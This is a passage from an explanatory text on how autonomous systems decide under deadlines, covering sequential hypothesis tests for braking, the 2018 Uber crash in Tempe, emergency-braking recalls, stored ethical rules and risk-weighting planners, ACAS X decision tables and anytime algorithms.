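The third frame raises the probability to 2.6 per cent, past the 1 per cent threshold. At 10 frames a second, the three frames take 0.3 s, which is longer than the quarter of a second that the car in the braking example had for deliberation. A van travelling at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time. About 37 of every 38 stops made at that probability would be unnecessary, and anyone who weights the two errors at 1 and 99 accepts that rate.

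In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general procedure for such cases, the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each measurement, the system works out how much likelier that measurement is if the danger is real, takes the logarithm and adds it to a running total, λ. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) gives the formal rule:

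- If λ reaches an upper threshold, a₁, stop and conclude that the danger is real.
- If λ falls to a lower threshold, −a₀, stop and conclude that it is not.
- Otherwise, take another measurement.

The designer chooses the thresholds based on the error rates they will tolerate. If they accept false alarms in 5 per cent of harmless cases and misses in 1 per cent of dangerous ones, a₁ is about log(0.99/0.05), or 3.0, and −a₀ is about log(0.01/0.95), or −4.6. A frame on which the detector fires adds log 3, or 1.1, to the running total. A silent frame is seven times as likely if nobody is there (0.7 against 0.1), so it subtracts log 7, or 1.9. Three firing frames in a row are therefore enough for the system to brake, and three silent ones are enough for it to dismiss the shape.

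Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer measurements on average than the sequential probability ratio test. The proof assumes independent measurements from an unchanging source. Without that assumption, the test is optimal only in a limiting case (*Toward Asymptotic Optimality*, 2023).

A designer can also decide when a system should stop observing by comparing losses. According to *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026), it should certainly stop once the expected loss from a wrong decision is no greater than the loss from making one more observation, because the observation could not then reduce the expected loss by more than it adds. If each frame adds a loss of 0.05 on the van's scale, the van should certainly stop observing when p is below 0.05 per cent or above 95 per cent. Anywhere in between, another frame may be worth the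 wait. So if the van has time, it may be right to wait at 2 per cent, even though it would brake at 1 per cent if it had to choose at once.

### What a deadline does to the thresholds

The time left affects the decision to stop, because a measurement is worth more when the system can still take others after it than when it is the last one before the deadline. *CC-AOS* (2026), a paper on learning when to stop, describes the decision as dependent on its stage for this reason.

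In the van's case, suppose that waiting does no harm until the deadline and that a known number of frames can still arrive before then. The van has no reason to wait for more frames if the probability would stay above 1 per cent even with the detector silent in all of them, or below 1 per cent even with it firing in all of them.

| Frames still to come | Brake at once if p is above | Stop watching if p is below |
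|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 0.34% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |

If three more frames are coming, the van can wait until it is nearly sure before it brakes, but if none are, it has to brake at a probability of only 1 per cent. Adding a penalty of 0.05 for each frame makes the van wait less. With two frames to come, it then brakes when the probability reaches 28 per cent instead of 33, and stops watching when the probability falls to 0.19 per cent instead of 0.11.

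*Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, by Frazier and Yu, proves a more general result for systems that do not know exactly when the deadline will come. If the two errors are equally bad, the two thresholds move towards each other until they meet. The proof requires missing the deadline to be at least half as bad as a wrong answer. Otherwise, a system in doubt might do better to let the time run out than to guess. The condition is reasonable for a van, because running out of time can mean hitting the child. But the result does not cover every kind of deadline. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) treats a related problem under more general assumptions, where the threshold need not move steadily in one direction and can even jump.

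The designer's goal for the test also matters. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test designed only to detect as much as possible by a fixed deadline. When measurements follow a normal distribution, this test never raises the alarm early, because an extreme later measurement could always reverse the verdict. A van using it would take all the available time on every shape, even one that was obviously a child. To get an early response, the designer has to penalize delay as well as set a deadline.

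A system also needs a default answer in case the deadline arrives while it is still in doubt. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on early warnings that a dialogue or a software agent's task is about to fail, adapts a method whose thresholds change over time. If the method has raised no alert by the end, it answers "no failure". This default is convenient, but it treats doubt as an all-clear. If missing a failure is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of failure is above 1 per cent.

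### When every frame repeats the same mistake

All the figures for the van assume that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose instead that a wet bin bag reflects a street lamp in a way that always sets off the detector. Every frame then has the same error, so ten frames provide no more evidence than one. The correct probability stays at 0.3 per cent, but software that triples the odds with each frame reaches 98 per cent after one second.

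Even a rare error can do this. Suppose that in 1 per cent of cases without a person, a reflection makes the detector fire on every frame, and that the errors are otherwise independent. A long run of detections could then come from a person or a reflection, and more detections barely help to tell them apart. If the software takes this into account, the probability that a person is present never rises above 4.7 per cent, however many frames arrive. That is still high enough to justify braking, but far below the near certainty that the simple calculation gives.

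Shared errors can also hide a danger. If the detector cannot recognize a child in a dark coat, it reports nobody in every frame, and each of those frames divides the van's estimated odds that someone is there by seven. Within half a second, those odds are close to zero.

A recall of Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks involved an error of this sort. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the manufacturer, Paccar, found that some radar units failed to save their settings and reverted to a default. The software then treated the radar as farther left than it was, and could mistake slow or stationary objects in the left lane for obstacles ahead. Every measurement had the same offset, so averaging thousands of them would not have removed it. Evidence from a different viewpoint, or from a sensor that fails in different ways, is more useful than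 another frame from the same sensor.

### Old records and missing ones

A correct record can go out of date. Suppose the van's sensors detected an empty kerb two seconds ago, and its software estimated a 0.01 per cent probability that a person was there. If the chance of someone stepping out is 0.1 per cent each second, the probability is now about 0.2 per cent. A faster processor would have produced the first estimate sooner, but only a new measurement can show whether the kerb is still empty. Positions also go out of date. A cyclist riding at 6 m/s is 3 m from the position recorded half a second ago. Software can allow for this by storing the time of each measurement and increasing the uncertainty as the record ages.

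Missing data do most harm when software replaces them with a reassuring value. Suppose the detector fires on three frames and the van then loses the fourth. If the loss has nothing to do with whether a person is there, the probability that someone is there should stay at 2.6 per cent. Software that treats the lost frame as showing no detection divides the odds by seven and gets 0.4 per cent, so the van does not brake. Missing data can also be a reason for caution. A parked lorry could be hiding a child on the kerb, so the van has more reason to slow down than if it could see that the kerb was empty.

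### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

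| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
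| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's radar detected the woman early enough, when she was roughly 107 m away and the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it treated her as a new object and ignored the positions it had already recorded, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

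Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's history, which was like resetting the van's odds to 1 to 999. Evidence arrived for more than four seconds, but the software kept losing it. The label also mattered less than the software's design implied, because a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian crossing the road would each have been a reason to slow down. The recorded positions could have shown that the object was crossing even while its label was in doubt.

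At 1.5 s the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. It then began *action suppression*, Uber's term for a one-second period in which it withheld braking. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the delay had begun.

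After that second, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, which it began to do 0.2 s before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car travelled about 22 m after it detected the emergency. If it had started braking at once, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h, because the software let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. With the limit of 20 m/s² each second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. The delay and the slow build-up of braking were both meant to prevent needless harsh braking, but each made the effect of the other worse. In principle, a system should require less evidence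 as a deadline approaches, but Uber's software waited an extra second for confirmation when it had 1.2 s left.

The NTSB was less critical of the delay itself, accepting that a short one might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, which was bound to make errors. It objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake when braking could only soften a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize between commands from the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

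The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and was streaming a television programme at the time. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture for its inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures to keep them from growing complacent, which all contributed to the crash. Other contributing causes were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

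Uber stopped testing on public roads and resumed in December 2018 after making many changes. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to soften a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put two people in each car and installed a camera to monitor the driver's attention. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

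Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But it had cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph (72 to 40 km/h) and was driving a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened at the old speed.

### Braking for nothing

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Braking for no visible reason makes such a collision more likely, though the NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

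Hyundai recalled about 421,000 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in the United States in 2026 because their emergency braking could start too early. FOX Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* cites 376 reports over 18 months. In four of these, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind, and four injuries were alleged. Hyundai described the camera software as "conservatively tuned", according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall*. That tuning guarded only against braking too late or not at all, and it put part of the risk on drivers behind the car.

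Hyundai's remedy was new software that starts braking at the time and distance a driver would expect, according to TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026). Meeting a driver's expectations is a different standard from minimizing expected harm, because those expectations take little account of the person in front of the car, who may be better off if the car brakes sooner than the driver expects.

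The consequences can be worse with heavy vehicles. According to Land Line, the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023. The agency had reviewed hundreds of reports of false activations, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. It had not established that the braking system caused each crash.

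These figures don't show that the thresholds were too low, because an assessor would also need to know how many collisions the same software prevented, and drivers seldom report crashes that were avoided. NHTSA faces the same difficulty with its rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new passenger vehicles from 2029. The agency announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that it was moving to extend the deadline. Land Line quotes the agency as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The extra two years may spare drivers some unnecessary stops, but in the meantime manufacturers may sell cars without a system that would have stopped for a pedestrian.

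## Settling moral questions before the system runs

An engineer who sets a braking threshold weighs false alarms against misses long before the van meets either. Designers can settle larger moral questions in advance too. They have months to argue about what a system may do and whose safety comes first, and they can consult lawyers, philosophers and the people affected. If they store their conclusions in the software, a system with a quarter of a second left only has to look something up, check a list or add a few numbers. The safe-distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, uses a definition of reasonable care that is settled before the car sets off.

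Stenseke's two conditions for a quick rule are that the machine recognises the case and that the response fits it. These conditions apply to every stored answer. Designers have stored prohibitions, rankings, weights and complete tables of actions, which differ in how much work they leave for the system and in how they fail.

### A veto on lethal action

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that researchers generally credit the first working system for machine ethics to Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech. Arkin's *ethical governor* is a separate module that intercepts the commands of an autonomous weapon's planning software. If a command involves lethal force, the governor takes three steps:

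1. It collects evidence about the situation and expresses it as logical statements.
2. It checks the proposed action against stored prohibitions and obligations, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled, the governor vetoes it.
3. If the action passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

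Applying the rules is quick because lawyers and officers have already written them. Most of the remaining work comes earlier, when software has to decide who or what the target is. Arkin's group called it "a major assumption" that a machine could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, and the group supplied the relevant facts in advance in its case studies.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95 per cent of combatants but also mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for combatants. In a town of 2,000 people where one in 20 is a combatant, the software would label 95 combatants and 95 civilians as combatants. A governor that allows attacks on combatants and forbids attacks on civilians would approve all 190 attacks. Half would be on civilians, even though the governor applied its rule correctly every time.

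The group also assumed that each identification would come with a measure of its uncertainty. If a rule required, say, a 99 per cent probability that the target is a combatant, the weapon would hold fire in all 190 cases. Somebody still has to choose that threshold, as with an emergency brake.

A veto also suits a weapon, which can usually hold fire, better than a van in motion, which would need a fallback action if a governor vetoed all its manoeuvres. Dennis and Fisher observe that most of the systems they surveyed can only veto or rank what other software proposes, and they argue that a machine sometimes has to suggest a better action itself. A later governor by Shim and Arkin does this. It monitors conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, whose faces may no longer show what they feel. If it detects signs of trouble such as raised voices, it intervenes with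 words or gestures. It has more time to reason than a machine that must prevent an accident.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Sometimes every available plan breaks some principle, and a list of prohibitions is not enough to choose between them. The ETHAN system, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed for unmanned aircraft, ranks the plans instead. Its designers assumed that earlier testing or verification had made the aircraft's normal behaviour ethically acceptable. In exceptional circumstances, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people" or one of the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then uses a stored *ethical policy* for the context to order the plans by their violations, and picks the best.

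Suppose an aircraft's engine fails and the planner finds three ways to land. One might hit people on a road, another would damage a parked aircraft, and the third would cross a runway without permission. If the policy ranks people above aircraft and aircraft above the Rules of the Air, ETHAN selects the plan that crosses the runway. This comparison is trivial, and almost all the remaining work is in finding and labelling the plans.

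The researchers checked ETHAN with *model checking*, a technique that examines every state a program can reach, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. They verified that the agent follows its policy correctly, so that if it selects a plan that violates a principle, all the other available plans were worse. This is a strong guarantee, but it does not cover the planner, which might miss a better plan or fail to detect someone walking across the runway. ETHAN would then choose badly without violating the property the researchers proved. The proof also does not establish whether the ranking is good.

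Ranking by labels alone also leaves out how likely and how serious each violation is. In the example, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody on the road would count as much as a near certainty of hitting them. Dennis and Fisher say the whole field has not settled whether such labels should include the severity of a violation and the uncertainty about it.

### A planner that weighs risks

Weights let a system account for probability and severity. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that distributes risk among road users according to fixed formulas. At each time step, the planner generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk each one creates for each person. It sorts the paths into four classes: physically impossible, leading to a collision,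 exceeding a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It then takes the best-scoring path from the best non-empty class, drives for one step and starts again.

The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm:

R = p × H

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. H runs from 0 to 1 and is an estimate of the probability of a serious injury, based on US crash data:

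H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here c₀, c₁ and c_area are constants fitted to the data, and Δv is the change in the person's velocity. The value of c_area depends on where the impact occurs. The lighter party's velocity changes more. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. The model has separate constants for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people, and by design it excludes age, gender and damage to property. For each pair of path and person, the planner keeps the highest risk that occurs at any moment along the path.

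A cost function combines four principles:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk of everyone in the scene, so that the planner minimises overall risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two people, which favours equal treatment.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It protects the worst-off.
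- J_R is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for it, which lies between 0 and 1. It makes the risk of people who broke a traffic rule, for example, count for less.

Somebody must choose the weights, *w*, in advance. The planner adds penalties for slow progress and discomfort if the best class is the valid one, but uses only risk if no path is valid.

Geisslinger and colleagues state that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the formulas as printed do not ensure this. J_B divides the sum of the risks by the number of people, *n*, but J_R does not. A person's risk is therefore multiplied by 1/n − r in the cost, where r is that person's share of responsibility. With five people, this factor is negative for anyone whose share exceeds 0.2, so increasing their risk would lower the combined cost of these two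 terms. Dividing J_R by *n* as well would fix the problem. The error may be only in the write-up, but readers can find it with a few lines of algebra because the rule is written down.

### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose the delivery van is about to overtake a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. Path A passes close to the cyclist. Path B leaves enough room that the van cannot hit the cyclist, but it passes close to the oncoming car. The probabilities and harms in this example are invented.

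| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 1% × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0 |
| Risk to the van's passenger | 0 | 4% × 0.15 = 0.006 |
| Risk to the car's driver | 0 | 4% × 0.15 = 0.006 |
| Total risk | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Average difference between two people | 0.0053 | 0.0040 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.8 | 0.15 |

Path A has the lower total risk, but Path B spreads the risk more evenly and is better for the worst-off, whether that means the person with the highest risk or the person who could suffer the greatest harm.

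The choice between the two paths depends on the weights, whose effect is hard to guess. The paths differ by 0.0013 in average risk and by 0.65 in greatest harm. If γ is 1 and equality has no weight, the planner chooses path A only if average risk has about 490 times the weight of greatest harm. If γ is 10, the ratio is still about 80. Equal weights are therefore not neutral in this example, because one principle outweighs the others.

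The worst-off term also leaves out probability. Even if path A carried only a one-in-a-million risk of hitting the cyclist, its greatest possible harm would still be 0.8. The planner's predictions follow a normal distribution, which never reaches zero, so someone has to decide how small a probability the software may ignore.

The maximum acceptable risk can settle the choice of path before the system does any weighing. If the limit for each person is 0.007, path A fails and the van takes path B. If it is 0.005, both paths fail and the van stays behind the cyclist. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a follow-up study, derives an accepted risk by comparing autonomous vehicles with other ways of travelling. In its simulations, lower limits reduced the risks of the planned paths.

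### What the simulations showed, and how long they took

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner, which accounts only for risk to its own vehicle, and a standard planner, which does not account for risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle, and they gave the other principles equal weight. They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The vehicle faced similar risks under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner significantly lowered the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

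These risks are estimates from the same model that the ethical planner used to minimise risk, so the simulated accidents are a more independent test. The accident results mostly agreed with the risk estimates, but the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents. So the evidence that the planner protects pedestrians and cyclists from injury is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their estimated risk. When the Technical University of Munich announced the planner (TUM, 2023), the researchers had tested it only in simulation and were planning road tests.

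Even with the weights set beforehand, the planner needs 12,000 estimates of probability and harm in every planning cycle when it considers 50 candidate paths, 12 road users and 20 time steps. The dissertation behind the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), describes several compromises made to save time. The planner looks only 2 seconds ahead, because longer horizons took more computation and brought no significant improvement. It estimates harm with a simple formula, and it checks whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap but doesn't calculate exactly which positions they could reach without colliding first.

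TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the public code for the planner, lists a running time of about 48 hours for all 2,000 scenarios, using ten parallel threads and a graphics processor. That is about 14 minutes of thread time per scenario. Even if each scenario lasted a minute, the software would have run at about a fourteenth of real speed. The running time includes writing up to 200 GB of log files and comes from research code in Python, so it is a poor guide to how fast a version built for a car could be. Still, these results are not evidence that the method is fast enough.

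### Whose view of the risk counts

Two people can face different risks from the same manoeuvre, partly because they know different things. An automated car overtaking a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot may have watched the other driver for several seconds. If the car then cuts in, its software may calculate a low risk even though the other driver had little chance to see it coming. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier planners, including the Munich one, for estimating risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view.

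The designer selects one of three costs for the vehicle's planner to minimise. The *egoistic* cost is the vehicle's own risk, given its uncertainty about the others. The *altruistic* cost is the risk to the others, given their probable uncertainty about the vehicle. The *collective* cost is the average of the two. The planner minimises the selected cost together with deviations from the vehicle's intended route and speed.

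The researchers compared the egoistic, collective and altruistic costs in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a highway. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic cost produced the highest total risk, because it put the vehicle in much more danger and made the others only slightly safer. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them.

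Tolksdorf and colleagues compared the collective planner only with their own egoistic and altruistic versions, so these results do not show that it is fairer than the Munich planner. The Munich planner's harm formula gives the cyclist a much larger Δv than the car, so their criticism that it ignores every difference between road users' perspectives is too harsh. But it leaves out what other people know about the vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set this uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The other road users in their simulations also did not react to the vehicle.

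Their paper also describes two faults that no choice of weights can correct. They used the same prediction network as the Munich planner and found that it often made physically impossible predictions, with too little uncertainty about the first moments. When this happened, they substituted a simple formula that assumes constant speed and turning. The other fault arose because their software saves time by evaluating probabilities only at a fixed grid of points. A very precise prediction can fall between the points, which makes the calculated risk zero even if a collision occurs. They prevented this by setting a minimum uncertainty.

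### Storing the whole decision in a table

When a situation involves only a few quantities, designers can work out the best action for every case in advance. One example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The version for airliners tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its predecessor, TCAS, uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move and a list of penalties. A near collision carries by far the largest penalty, with smaller ones for issuing an alert or reversing earlier advice.

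A computer on the ground then works backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. It calculates the expected cost of each possible instruction one step before that moment, uses the results for the step before that, and so on. This method, called *dynamic programming*, produces a table of costs for each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, time remaining and current instruction. In flight, the system estimates its position in the table about once a second, allows for sensor uncertainty and gives the instruction with the lowest expected cost. Looking several steps ahead takes no extra time in flight, because the table already includes the later consequences.

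The size of the table limits the method. If a designer divides five quantities into 20 steps each, the table has 3.2 million entries for each instruction. Another aircraft that adds three quantities raises this to 25.6 billion. A street contains many more moving things, and the relevant facts about them are harder to list, so no designer could store a complete policy for the delivery van this way.

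The table can also be wrong if the aircraft behave differently from the model, for instance because a pilot responds late or turns the wrong way. Compressing a table can introduce further errors. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers approximated a large table with 45 small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that many of these networks had certain desired properties, and found inputs for which some networks violated other desired properties.

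The cost list is short enough for people to argue about, but nobody could judge the fairness of millions of table entries by reading them. If people decide that needless alerts deserve more weight, because pilots who hear too many stop trusting them, engineers can change one number and recompute the table.

### People who disagree and situations that change

In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that designers cannot settle ethical questions once and for all, because people's values differ, conflict and change with the situation. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance the quality of its data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby. The acceptable level of disturbance may depend on the season, and the acceptable amount of filming may depend on whether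 the drone is over a nature reserve or a housing estate. A fixed set of weights for these concerns would be wrong for some of these places and people, however carefully the designers chose it.

The paper uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between *hard ethics*, the limits set by law and safety rules, and *soft ethics*, the choices that remain within those limits. The drone must always obey airspace rules. For everything else, Autili and colleagues want designers to specify how the system learns about people's preferences, detects conflicts and negotiates a compromise while it is operating. They would keep regulation and ethical analysis at the design stage.

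The objection is sound, particularly for systems that work in many different places. But Autili and colleagues say they offer a research agenda and no concrete solution. They acknowledge that negotiation takes extra computing effort and may not reach an agreement, and that some affected people cannot take part. They also ask how a system could learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it.

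The van has too little time to negotiate in an emergency. If five parties took turns sending one 50 ms message in each of ten rounds, an agreement would take 2.5 s, ten times as long as the car in the braking example had to deliberate. The drone's operators, however, could agree on a minimum altitude with the residents the day before a flight. A system can therefore adapt to local values and still only look up a number at the critical moment, if the people concerned settle that number early enough.

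### What inspection and proof can offer

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that people can examine the rules before anyone gets hurt. Dennis and Fisher argue that a community should expect a high standard of verification from any machine that could seriously damage something it regards as a moral value, and should be able to find out why the machine acted as it did. They recommend separating the part that gathers evidence from the part that applies the rules, so that engineers can test the first for accuracy and prove properties of the second. Geisslinger and colleagues make a similar case for the maximum acceptable risk. A published limit lets a society debate how much risk it will accept in return for mobility, which is difficult if the limit is only implicit in the software's behaviour.

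Some forms of fixed answer are easier to inspect than others. An official can read a ranking of three principles and object to it, but few people could tell from a list of weights that the van will take path B. Dennis and Fisher warn that optimising several goals at once makes a system harder to explain and verify. Even explicit rules can become hard to follow. Dennis and Fisher cite GenEth, a system that learns from ethicists which of two actions is preferable. In a fairly simple case study with a care robot, it divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions, each with its own verdict. Programmers can also make mistakes in coding such rules, and the rules may not express what people value.

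Someone must also have the authority to set fixed rules. Geisslinger and colleagues did not commit to particular weights, because countries, cultures and individuals may want different ones, and called for a social consensus among road users. Geisslinger later derived weights from a survey. A survey can measure its participants' preferences, but pedestrians who never took part will bear some of the risk.

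Designers can sometimes let operators choose how a system ranks its principles without giving up verification. A system with five principles has 120 possible strict rankings, and engineers could model-check an agent like ETHAN with each of them before release. A regulator could rule out unacceptable rankings, such as those that put property above people, and operators in different places could choose among the rest. The aircraft would load its ranking before take-off and apply it as quickly as a built-in one.

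## Using the time left for deliberation

A stored ranking lets an aircraft with ETHAN's software choose instantly among three ways of landing, but a planner has to find those options first. If the planner kept searching, it might find a fourth that put nobody at risk, but the aircraft would lose height in the meantime. The software therefore has to decide as it runs whether to keep deliberating or act on the best option it has found.

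### Algorithms that can stop early

An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment with a usable answer, whereas many programs give none until they finish. The term comes from Dean and Boddy (1988), *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, a paper on planning in which the time to respond varies and a good response takes complex reasoning. Fast approximate methods already existed, but Dean and Boddy argued that even algorithms that count as tractable are too slow for many planning tasks, where a planner needs the best answer it can compute in the time it has.

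The delivery van's planner could work this way by starting with "slow down in lane" and then testing other manoeuvres one at a time, always keeping the best so far. A *contract algorithm* must be given its running time in advance. With 100 ms, it can choose how many manoeuvres to test and how far ahead to look to fit that time, but if it is interrupted after 60 ms, it may have no usable result. Some components of D3 work roughly this way, picking a method to fit their share of the deadline.

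A designer can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling the time allowed for each run. With runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 ms, if the van is interrupted just before the fourth run ends, at 150 ms, it must use the answer from the 40 ms run. In the worst case, this method takes almost four times as long to reach the same answer as a single run with a known deadline.

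To decide how long to run either kind of algorithm, a designer needs its *performance profile*, the expected quality of its answer as a function of computing time. Developers usually estimate this by running the program on many sample problems. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder case of a system that combines several such algorithms. For example, if the van's detector takes another 20 ms, the planner gets a better picture of the street but has 20 ms less to plan.

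### What more computing is worth

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Eric Horvitz, and separately Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, applied decision theory to computation. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the choice minus the loss from the delay. A computation that could not change the van's choice has no benefit, however much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose the van's best plan so far has an expected harm of 2, and another 50 ms of search has a 30 per cent chance of finding a plan with a harm of 1. Before counting the delay, the search lowers the expected harm by 0.3. If delay adds 4 units of harm per second, the extra 50 ms adds 0.2, so the van should keep searching. At 20 units per second, it adds 1, and the van should act.

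With a performance profile, a designer can calculate the best stopping time directly. Suppose that t seconds of deliberation improve on the fallback action by V(1 − e^(−t/τ)). V is the most that deliberation can gain, and τ (tau) is the time it takes to achieve about 63 per cent of that gain. If delay costs c per second, the net gain is

V(1 − e^(−t/τ)) − ct

The system should continue until the gain from the next instant, (V/τ)e^(−t/τ), falls to c. This happens at

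t = τ ln(V / (cτ))

With V = 10 and τ = 0.1 s, the results are:

| Cost of delay per second | Best stopping time | Improvement | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 s | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.07 s | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 s | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for delay is 100 or more per second, the system should act at once. If the penalty is 20 per second, it should stop deliberating after 0.16 s, even if it has 0.25 s available, as the car does in the braking example. Using the full 0.25 s would lower the net gain to 4.2.

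A faster computer can shorten or lengthen deliberation. If τ falls to 0.05 s, the best stopping time at a cost of 20 drops to 0.12 s, because the program reaches a good answer sooner. At a cost of 100 it rises from zero to 0.03 s, because a little deliberation now does more good than the delay does harm.

### Where looking one step ahead goes wrong

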